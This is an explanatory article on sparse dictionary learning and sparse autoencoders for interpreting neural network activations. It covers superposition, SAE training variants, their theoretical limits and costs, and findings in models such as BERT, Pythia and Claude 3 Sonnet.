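# Sparse dictionary learning for interpreting neural network activations

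## What problem does sparse dictionary learning address?

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that learn a long list of elements from data and represent each data point as a sum of a few of them. The list is called the dictionary, and "sparse" refers to the small number of elements in each sum. Neuroscientists and signal-processing engineers developed these methods in the 1990s and 2000s, mainly for images. More recently, researchers have applied them to the numbers that artificial neural networks compute between input and output, hoping that each dictionary element will match something a person can name, such as a language, a grammatical role or the front of a car. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does from its internal workings.

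### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list that the network computes at one layer for one piece of the input. That piece is a token (a word or part of a word) in a language model, and a small square patch of the image in many vision models. An activation can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

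Most current language models are transformers. A transformer starts with a vector for each token, and each layer adds a change to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. In a typical layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a computation on that token alone. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a vector late in the network still contains what the early layers contributed. After the last layer, the network converts the total into a prediction.

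A neuron is one position in the intermediate list of numbers that an MLP block computes and passes through a nonlinear function. It affects the rest of the network by adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current value (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

The obvious way to interpret a network is to take one neuron at a time, collect the inputs that activate it most, and look for what they share. This sometimes works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons in image classifiers that respond to curves or to dog heads, but adds that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons look polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces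 and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls how bad the situation looked in 2023, when *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model for interpretability and the median neuron got 0 out of 14.

The word "apparently" matters in that definition because the inputs that activate a neuron can seem unrelated even when the neuron has the same effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the word "John" to the output. Some polysemanticity may therefore reflect how people look at neurons. But for several years, most of the field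 treated it as a property of the neurons themselves and looked for a different unit of analysis.

### Features as directions

The replacement unit is the direction. Suppose that a network keeps track of many properties of its input, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". Call these properties features, and let fᵢ(x) be the value of feature i on input x, with zero meaning absent. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own fixed direction wᵢ in the space of activations, and that the activation is roughly the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

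h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + f_d(x)w_d

Here h(x) is the activation and d is the number of features. The feature values fᵢ(x) may depend on the input in complicated ways. For example, recognising French takes more than a simple sum over letters. Only the step from feature values to activation has to be a weighted sum.

Much of the early support for the idea that concepts correspond to directions came from research on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older language systems assigned to words. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", which suggests that royalty and gender each have a direction. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, give the example of "apple", which breaks down into 0.09 of a "dessert" direction, 0.11 of "organism", 0.16 of "fruit", 0.22 of "mobile & IT", and 0.42 of everything else.

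The formula alone places almost no constraint on a representation, because any vector can be written as a weighted sum of directions, such as the coordinate axes with the vector's own entries as weights. The hypothesis has content because it also requires that the fᵢ be meaningful properties and that each keep the same direction across inputs. Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends on what one takes the features to be, as Elhage and colleagues concede.

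Nothing in the formula says that a feature's direction must coincide with a neuron, and this alone is enough to produce polysemantic neurons. Take two features and two neurons, with each feature on its own neuron, so that n₁ = f₁ and n₂ = f₂. Now rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees:

n₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and n₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Both neurons now respond to both features, so neither neuron can be interpreted as a single feature. But the two feature directions are still at right angles, and a weighted sum of the neurons' activations recovers each feature exactly, even when both are active: f₁ = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and f₂ = (n₂ − n₁)/√2. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this case to distinguish polysemantic neurons, which depend on the choice of coordinates, from overlap between features, which does not.

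Such rotations are possible in the residual stream. One could apply an invertible linear map to the stream and undo it in the weights that read from the stream, which would change the coordinates without changing the network's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful. In MLP layers, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to align with individual neurons. If rotation were the only problem, finding the right set of axes would solve it, and there could be no more axes than dimensions.

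### Superposition, with two features in one dimension

The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions. An m-dimensional space can fit only m directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference. Projecting the activation onto a unit-length wᵢ to read feature i gives fᵢ plus a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ.

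In high dimensions, the unavoidable overlap between feature directions can be small. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, gives a lower limit on the largest overlap in any set of directions. For ten thousand unit-length directions in a thousand dimensions, that limit is about 0.03, on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Interference also does harm only when overlapping features are active together, and many features are very rare. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models know about people who are only modestly well known. Each of these people presumably appears in far less than one token in a million, so a dimension reserved for each would be unused nearly all the time.

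The smallest example shows the whole mechanism. Let f₁ and f₂ be two independent features, each equal to 1 on 5% of inputs and to 0 otherwise, and let the network store both in a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

The two directions, +1 and −1, are opposites. One method of recovering the features estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Another method uses only straight-line formulas, and the best one for f₁ is 0.05 + h/2.

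| f₁ | f₂ | Share of inputs | h | ReLU readout of f₁ | Best linear readout of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.75% | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU readout is right in the first three rows and wrong in the last, so its mean squared error is 0.0025. The variance of f₁ is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so R-squared, the share of this variance the readout explains, is 1 − 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.95. The same holds for f₂ by symmetry. In general, R-squared is 1 − p/(1 − p) for features that are active with probability p, so it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

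The linear readout does much worse. Its R-squared is 0.5 however rare the features are, because half of the variation in h comes from f₂ and a straight line cannot remove it. So when a linear probe (a linear classifier or predictor trained with labels to read one named property) performs poorly, that is weak evidence that the network lacks the property.

When both features are active, they cancel and give h = 0, which is also the value when neither is active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. With these numbers, one in twenty occurrences of each feature is lost. The shared code has a total squared error of 0.005 per input, compared with 0.05 if the network gives the dimension to f₁ and always guesses 0 for f₂. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half. This calculation assumes that the features are independent, and two features that usually appeared together would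 be a bad pair to store this way.

Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important of five features and dropped the rest. When the five features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. A purely linear version never stored more features than it had dimensions. These experiments used synthetic data with known features, and researchers sharply disagree about how far large trained networks do the same.

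If a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Separating the features requires a list of more directions than there are dimensions, and a rule for working out which few are active on a given input. Probes cannot supply this list, because a probe only tests for properties that someone thought of beforehand.

### From image patches to transformers

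Olshausen and Field had already developed an algorithm for this kind of problem in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), while trying to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to short edges at particular places and angles. They wrote an image patch as a weighted sum of small basis images and searched for the basis that minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on spreading activity over many weights. The algorithm learned 192 basis images from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten landscape photographs. Most were localised, oriented edge-like patterns similar to what physiologists measure in those cells. Principal component analysis, which finds directions of greatest variance at right angles to each other, does not produce such patterns. Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images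 assembled from known parts, and it recovered the parts even when they overlapped. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) focused on the overcomplete case, in which the code has more elements than the input has effective dimensions.

Engineers studied the same problem under the name dictionary learning and called the elements atoms. Finding the sparsest combination of atoms for a signal is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) alternates between finding a sparse combination for every training example with the dictionary fixed, and adjusting the atoms and their weights to reduce the remaining error. The paper presents the method as a generalisation of k-means clustering, the extreme case where each example may use only one atom, with a weight of one.

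Results from compressed sensing gave reason to expect success. This field studies how to recover a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. If at most k of the d entries are nonzero, a number of sums proportional to k log(d/k) is enough, given a suitable set of directions and a decoder that searches for sparse solutions. With a single linear readout, the number of sums needed grows roughly with the square of k, as Shi and colleagues explain. But these guarantees assume that the directions are known, and in a trained network they have to be found.

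Yun and colleagues were early to apply sparse dictionary learning to transformers. They learned one dictionary for the activations from all layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model, and examined the words on which each element had its largest weights. In later layers, one element distinguished "left" as a verb, in the sense of departing, from other uses of the word. Its average weight was no higher for the verb at layer 0, but it was higher at layer 2, and by layer 4 the weights almost separated the two groups. A classifier using only this weight at layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. This is a striking result for a weight learned without labels, though it concerns a single word chosen as an illustration. Other elements responded to runs of adjectives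 or to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)".

This method requires solving an optimisation problem for every activation. Bricken and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to encode an activation into a few active units and rebuild it from them. Sparse autoencoders have since become the standard tool.

### Features and latents

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network itself represents. A latent is one unit of a learned dictionary, with its direction and its value on each input. Researchers often call latents "features", but a latent is only a candidate until they show that it corresponds to a feature. A dictionary learning algorithm returns a full set of latents for any activations, including activations that no sparse sum of meaningful directions describes well.

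Olshausen and Field could compare their artificial test results with the parts they had put in, and Elhage and colleagues knew the features of their toy networks because they had chosen them. The features of a trained language model are not known in advance. One latent may blend two features, several latents may divide one feature between them, and a latent may track a regularity of the text that the network never uses. The element for "left" in BERT is a latent whose score on verbs shows that the information is present at layer 4 and readable from one number, but not whether BERT relies on that direction in its later layers. Testing that requires changing the activation and observing what happens to the output.

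## How does a sparse autoencoder learn features from activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. An encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. A decoder multiplies each nonzero latent by its atom and adds the results. Training starts with random atoms and adjusts both parts until the sums come close to the original activations. Training uses no labels, so any meaning the latents acquire comes from the statistics of the activations and the requirement to use few atoms at a time.

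### One training step

Researchers first choose a place in the network, run a large body of text through it, and record the activation vector there for every token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4 five sixths of the way through the network. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They then centred each vector and scaled it to length one.

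The encoder, the decoder and the loss are then, in the original design of Bricken and colleagues:

u = W(h − c) + b

z = ReLU(u)

ĥ = c + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_N a_N

Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)

- h is the activation, a vector of m numbers, and ĥ is its reconstruction.
- N is the number of latents, which the researcher chooses and which is usually many times m.
- W is the encoder matrix, with one row of m weights for each latent, and b holds one bias per latent.
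- c is an offset of m numbers, which plays the part of a typical activation. The encoder subtracts it and the decoder adds it back.
- u holds the pre-activations, one per latent, and z is the code that remains after the ReLU.
- a₁ to a_N are the dictionary's atoms, each a vector of length one.
- ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction.
- λ sets the price of activity. The sum it multiplies is the L1 norm of the code, which is a plain sum here because no zᵢ is negative.

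In the last step, an optimiser calculates how the loss on a batch of activations would change with each entry of W, b, c and the atoms, and moves every entry slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training then rescales each atom to length one before the next batch. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty by halving every zᵢ and doubling every atom, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

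The goal is to keep L0, the number of active latents, small. But L0 changes in jumps and gives the optimiser no useful gradient, so training uses the L1 penalty instead. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that increasing λ, the weight on this penalty, makes the codes sparser but the reconstructions worse.

### A dictionary with three atoms

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three atoms, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with the offset and biases at zero. The activation h = (1.2, 1.6) can be reconstructed exactly from the first two atoms, with the code z = (1.2, 1.6, 0), or from the third alone, with z = (0, 0, 2). Blends of these two codes, such as z = (0.6, 0.8, 1), also give h exactly.

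The reconstruction error is zero for all three codes, so they differ only in the L1 term of the loss. The L1 norm is 2.8 for the two-atom code, 2.4 for the even blend and 2.0 for the one-atom code, because a straight line to a point is shorter than two legs at a right angle. Training therefore moves towards the one-atom code.

Preferring the one-atom code assumes that the sparser description matches the features the network stored. If the network had stored two separate features along a₁ and a₂, and both were active, the one-atom code would be sparser but incorrect.

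The penalty also distorts the code it selects. With λ = 0.4 and only the third atom in use, the loss as a function of its value z is

(2 − z)² + 0.4z

The slope is −2(2 − z) + 0.4, which is zero at z = 1.8. The loss there is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76, against 0.80 at the correct value of 2. The best code under this loss is therefore too small, and it reconstructs the activation (1.2, 1.6) as (1.08, 1.44). This effect is called shrinkage. When only one atom is active, its coefficient shrinks by λ/2 regardless of its size, so weak features lose proportionally more, and any feature below 0.2 in this example is set to zero.

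### Gates and thresholds against shrinkage

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) attributes shrinkage to using the same encoder output to determine which latents are active and how large they are. A sparsity penalty is necessary for the first purpose but only harms the second. The Gated SAE therefore computes two pre-activations for each latent. One opens or closes a gate, and the other passes through a ReLU to give the latent's size. Both use the same encoder direction and differ only in scale and bias, which adds two parameters per latent. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's pre-activations. Because the gate jumps from 0 to 1, it provides no gradient for training, so an additional loss term trains its pre-activations to reconstruct the activation by themselves through a frozen copy of the decoder.

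To compare designs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced a language model's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Their scale, "loss recovered", runs from 0% for replacing the activation with zeros to 100% for a perfect reconstruction. At many sites in the openly available models Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the Gated SAE matched the ordinary SAE's score with about half as many active latents. Each training step of a Gated SAE takes 50% more compute, so the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to compensate. The Gated latents were not clearly more interpretable. Raters who did not know which design a latent came from scored them 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26.

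In a follow-up test on a one-layer model, the same group froze an ordinary SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. The L1 penalty had apparently also caused the SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling could not fix.

A single threshold can replace the gate. JumpReLU leaves pre-activations above a threshold θ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The three-atom dictionary shows why this helps. If each row of W equals the matching atom, the pre-activations for (1.2, 1.6) are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0.

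| Nonlinearity | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, all biases 0 | (1.2, 1.6, 2.0) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| ReLU, all biases −1.6 | (0, 0, 0.4) | (0.24, 0.32) |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 1.8 | (0, 0, 2.0) | (1.2, 1.6) |

Because the atoms overlap, the first two latents have positive pre-activations when they should be inactive. A ReLU can remove these false positives only with a negative bias, which also reduces the true value. Larger encoder weights could restore the true value for this input, but would make it too large for stronger inputs.

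*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) gives every latent its own learned threshold θ and directly penalises L0, the number of active latents. Thresholds are difficult to learn because a small change to one has no effect on most inputs. But the average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because some pre-activations always lie close to the threshold. Training uses these pre-activations to estimate the slope of the average loss. It raises θ when the activations just above it reduce the error by less than λ, the penalty for one active latent.

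On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs at every sparsity level, and matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs, which set the number of active latents directly. JumpReLU also needs only one ordinary pass per training step. However, JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up fewer than 80 of the 131,000 latents in a dictionary, or less than 0.06%.

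### Setting L0 directly, and keeping latents alive

With an L1 penalty, a researcher who wants 32 active latents has to train repeatedly with different values of λ until the count comes out right. The TopK design of Gao and colleagues keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W(h − c))

The loss is then the squared error alone. In the example above, TopK with k = 1 gives the exact code (0, 0, 2). To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues held the set of active latents fixed and searched for the values that reconstructed the activations best. These values were larger on average than the encoder's for ReLU autoencoders, but not for TopK autoencoders. TopK also had lower error than ReLU at equal sparsity, and the gap grew with dictionary size. It did about as well as Gated.

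Training fits the autoencoder to a particular k, the number of latents allowed to be active at once. Reconstruction gets worse if noticeably more latents are allowed after training. Adding a second loss term computed with 4k latents corrects this but makes reconstruction at k slightly less accurate. Sparsity also means little when k approaches the dimension of the activation. With 512 active latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, many latents were active on a large share of inputs, and their effects on the output were harder to interpret.

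A separate problem with large dictionaries is dead latents, which stop activating altogether. A latent at zero adds nothing to the reconstruction, so there is no training signal to improve it, and it stays at zero. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. In a dictionary of 34 million latents that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million were alive. Bricken and colleagues had periodically reset dead latents to new starting values.

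Gao and colleagues use an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, which they define as latents that have not activated for about 10 million tokens. On each input, the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, are used to reconstruct h − ĥ, the part that the live latents missed. The error of this second reconstruction is added to the total loss with a weight of 1/32. This gives the dead latents a gradient that trains them to represent what the dictionary still lacks, and it adds about 10% to the compute. Combined with initializing each encoder row parallel to its atom, the auxiliary loss left only 7% of latents dead in a dictionary of 16 million.

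Even with the auxiliary loss, some latents die at very low L0. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations with known features, found more dead latents at an L0 of 15 in two later designs, BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka. These latents activated occasionally, but so rarely that they counted as dead, which suggests that training had settled in a poor solution.

### Three changes to the training target

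TopK uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a technical term, which Gao and colleagues called probably suboptimal. BatchTopK instead selects latents across a whole batch. For a batch of 1,000 activations and an average of 32 latents each, it keeps the 32,000 largest pre-activations, so one input may use sixty latents and another five. The drawback is that whether a latent is active for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch. It is less clear how much the flexibility helps. When Gao and colleagues switched trained TopK dictionaries to a fixed threshold, which also lets the count vary, reconstruction was no better at equal average sparsity, so any benefit would have to come from training with a variable count.

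Matryoshka SAEs address a side effect of sparsity. Representing a red triangle with one latent uses fewer active latents than representing it with separate latents for "red" and "triangle", so training tends to merge features. It also tends to keep a general latent from activating wherever a specific one can replace it, which is called absorption. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and requires nested parts of the dictionary, each containing the previous one, to reconstruct the activation separately. The earliest latents must reconstruct it without the more specific later ones, so they stay general. Shi and colleagues report the results of Bussmann and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B. In a test of latents for the first letter of words, an absorption score fell from 0.49 to 0.05 at equal sparsity, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. That is a large improvement for a small loss,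 but the test covered only one kind of feature. In networks trained on board games, where the relevant features are known, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs. They also impose a hierarchy that the network may not have.

All these designs treat an error in a direction as important when the activations vary a lot along it, whether or not the network uses that direction. End-to-end training replaces the activation with the reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and minimises the difference between the resulting predictions and the original ones. Shi and colleagues review work by Braun and colleagues in which this damaged the model's predictions less than 45% as much as an ordinary SAE did at equal L0. The improvement comes from using fewer latents on directions that barely affect the output. In one case, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents near a single high-variance direction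 that had little effect on the output after the first token, while a version trained on both the output and later activations used two.

If an SAE is trained only to match the language model's original output, its reconstruction may lead to the right prediction through different computations in the later layers. Runs with different random starting points also gave different latents. Training the SAE to match the later layers' activations as well keeps the computation closer to the original. Both methods run the remaining layers of the language model at every training step, which ordinary SAE training does not require.

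These figures don't support a single ranking of the designs. Gated and end-to-end training each roughly halved the number of latents needed, in different ways, and Shi and colleagues found no study that compared or combined them. Comparisons of Gated with TopK differ in dictionary size, fidelity measure and treatment of dead latents.

### What a one-step encoder misses

An SAE computes its code with one matrix multiplication and one simple nonlinearity, whereas the older methods search for a code separately for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortised inference, in which the encoder is trained once and then computes codes quickly, but may miss better ones.

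With the three-atom dictionary, a ReLU encoder cannot produce all the right codes even if only one feature is ever active, at any positive strength. The right code uses a₁ alone for (5, 0), a₂ alone for (0, 5) and a₃ alone for (3, 4). For latent 3 to stay inactive on every positive multiple of (1, 0), neither its first encoder weight nor its bias can be positive. The multiples of (0, 1) rule out a positive second weight in the same way. Its pre-activation therefore cannot be positive on (3, 4) either, so latent 3 never activates. A search finds the right code because it compares the atoms and finds that a₁ fits (5, 0) exactly. TopK with k = 1 also compares latents and gets these cases right.

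The encoder fails because it has to handle every feature strength. If features always had strength 5, latent 3 could use the weights (2.5, 2.5) and a bias of −12.5, which give 0 for the first two activations and 5 for the third. So an encoder may do well on the activations that occur even though it cannot do well on all possible ones.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that when sparse codes with two or more active entries are compressed into fewer dimensions, an encoder made of one linear map and a fixed nonlinearity cannot recover all of them. This holds even when compressed sensing could. The encoder's N pre-activations are all weighted sums of the same m inputs, where m is smaller than N, so they cannot vary independently enough.

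Their experiments measured the loss on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the codes from iterative search correlated over 10% better with the true codes than the SAE's did. An encoder with a hidden layer did only slightly better than the SAE on the codes, but about 10% better on the dictionary. A wider gap appeared with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

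O'Neill and colleagues got different results on real activations, when they trained three dictionaries on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each of 500 latents per dictionary, and a second copy used the explanation to predict where the latent would be active. The median F1 score of these predictions was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer, and around 0.6 for both the SAE and the iterative search. The researchers suspect that their iterative method was poorly tuned, and they could not say why the hidden layer helped so much. The result is evidence against the fear that stronger encoders produce uninterpretable latents, but it gives little support to iterative search on language models.

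There is also a principled argument for a weak encoder. A later layer of the network applies only a linear map and a simple nonlinearity to the activation, so the network may be unable to use a feature that takes a hundred optimisation steps to recover. In that case, an encoder that recovers the feature finds more than the network can use. O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations are the product of many rounds of attention and MLP computation, so a single linear step is too strict a standard. The disagreement is about whether the network relies on the additional latents, which scores for explanations do not measure.

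### When theory guarantees the true dictionary

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the lowest-loss SAE finds the true directions when activations really are sparse sums of fixed directions. It studies a simplified SAE with no biases and no L1 penalty, whose encoder rows equal its atoms. The paper assumes that each true feature is zero with probability S, independently of the others, and that directions that share dimensions form regular shapes, such as opposite pairs or triangles, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. If the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features, the true directions minimise the reconstruction loss, but the codes can still be wrong.

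In one example, feature 1 has its own dimension, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along a second one. If the three true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). Feature 2, the strongest, looks weaker than feature 1 in this code, and feature 3 is missing. In another example, three features point in directions 120 degrees apart and have true values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the code is (0.3, 0, 0).

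In the first case, the opposite features have cancelled inside the network, so a search for the sparsest code would return (0.5, 0.2, 0) too. In the second, that search would return (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the activation exactly and keeps the second feature visible, though its values are still too low. A better encoder could therefore recover only part of the loss, because the rest comes from how the network stored the features.

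As S approaches 1, almost every input has at most one active feature, so features don't interfere with each other and the code is correct. Cui and colleagues also prove that the solution is unique in this limit, apart from the order of the latents, if the number of latents equals the number of features. In practice, nobody knows the number of features. Features can also be rare without the network being close to this limit. If a network has 100,000 features and each is active on one input in 10,000, an input has ten active features on average.

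The same analysis suggests that giving less weight to reconstruction errors in the dimensions where more features overlap would partly remedy the problem. Cui and colleagues used variance as a rough guide to the overlap and raised the score for automatic explanations by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the twelve layers of Pythia-160M. The gain is modest but consistent, and it does not directly show whether the latents match true features.

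Other theorems reach more or less favourable conclusions depending on their assumptions. Shi and colleagues cite a result that one SAE variant is guaranteed to recover features under a particular model of how activations arise. They also cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues in which different dictionaries can satisfy the same objective, which leads to absorption and dead latents. Applying a favourable theorem to a language model requires knowing that its activations meet the theorem's conditions, but those conditions concern the same features that the dictionary is supposed to reveal.

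### What a dictionary costs

A small dictionary takes little compute to train. O'Neill and colleagues trained one on GPT-2 small with 16,896 latents for 768 dimensions, or about 26 million weights, using 406 million tokens of text. Covering a whole model takes more compute. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU dictionaries on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 14 Nvidia H20 processors, in batches of 20,480 tokens, from a training set of about 9 billion tokens. They fitted dictionaries at three sites in each of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers, which makes 84 sites, and each site can have several dictionaries that differ in size or sparsity. They trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

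At the upper end, Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, in batches of 131,072 tokens, with the dictionary split into 512 parts. Because few latents are active at once, most operations can skip the zeros, which in theory reduces compute by up to a factor of six. Only the encoder's first multiplication has to involve every latent.

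Training compute grows faster than dictionary size. For autoencoders trained on GPT-4 activations, the number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. A dictionary with ten times as many latents therefore needs about 4.5 times as many tokens and about ten times as much compute per token, or about 45 times as much compute in total. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their largest dictionary to convergence. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error.

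When this dictionary's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Yet the same dictionary scores 98.2% on loss recovered. That metric's baseline replaces the residual stream with zeros, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. A difference of one or two points can therefore mean a large loss of ability.

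## What have dictionaries revealed in language models?

The first language models on which researchers trained sparse autoencoder dictionaries were tiny even for 2023. Later work on much larger models repeated the early studies' tests of whether people can tell what a latent responds to and whether changing it has the effect its meaning suggests.

### First results on small transformers

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations of these neurons, and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely. One of the researchers rated how interpretable latents and neurons were, without knowing which was which. The rater scored weak and strong activations separately, because many neurons look interpretable only when they are strongly active. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and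 0 for neurons.

The most detailed example in *Towards Monosemanticity* is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters. The dictionary was trained only on activations, not on the network's output, so this is separate evidence that the network uses the latent's direction. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a very similar latent (correlation 0.91).

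Bricken and colleagues chose this example because character codes make Arabic easy to identify, but the latent still matches it imperfectly. It does not activate on the common prefix "al-", which a different latent detects. Larger dictionaries have more specialized latents, and one had over a hundred for the word "the" in different contexts. The dictionary of 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the MLP block's contribution to prediction, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

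At about the same time, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) studied the residual streams of two openly available models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. GPT-4 predicted each latent's activations from a written description, and the latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Latents scored higher than single coordinates of the stream, random directions, and directions found by two older methods, principal and independent component analysis. But this advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer. The scores were also modest in absolute terms, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five latents in one dictionary.

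Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents isolate a particular behaviour. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which should continue with "Bob". They then replaced some latents' values with those from a sentence with a different name in Bob's place, and measured how close the model's predictions came to its predictions for the second sentence. Getting equally close took fewer changes with latents than with principal components. Sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so they could not bring the predictions as close, no matter how many latents the researchers changed.

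### Millions of latents in production models

In 2024, two companies applied the method to models in public use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance.

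| Latents | Share dead | Latents alive | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The last column is an example of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent in a small one. Larger dictionaries also add concepts. For example, the two larger dictionaries have latents for earthquakes, but the smallest has no counterpart to these near San Francisco.

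The best-known latent is for the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. It also responds to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the latent at ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the direction can affect the output in the expected way. It is weaker evidence of what the latent does at ordinary strengths, because no normal input produces such a high value.

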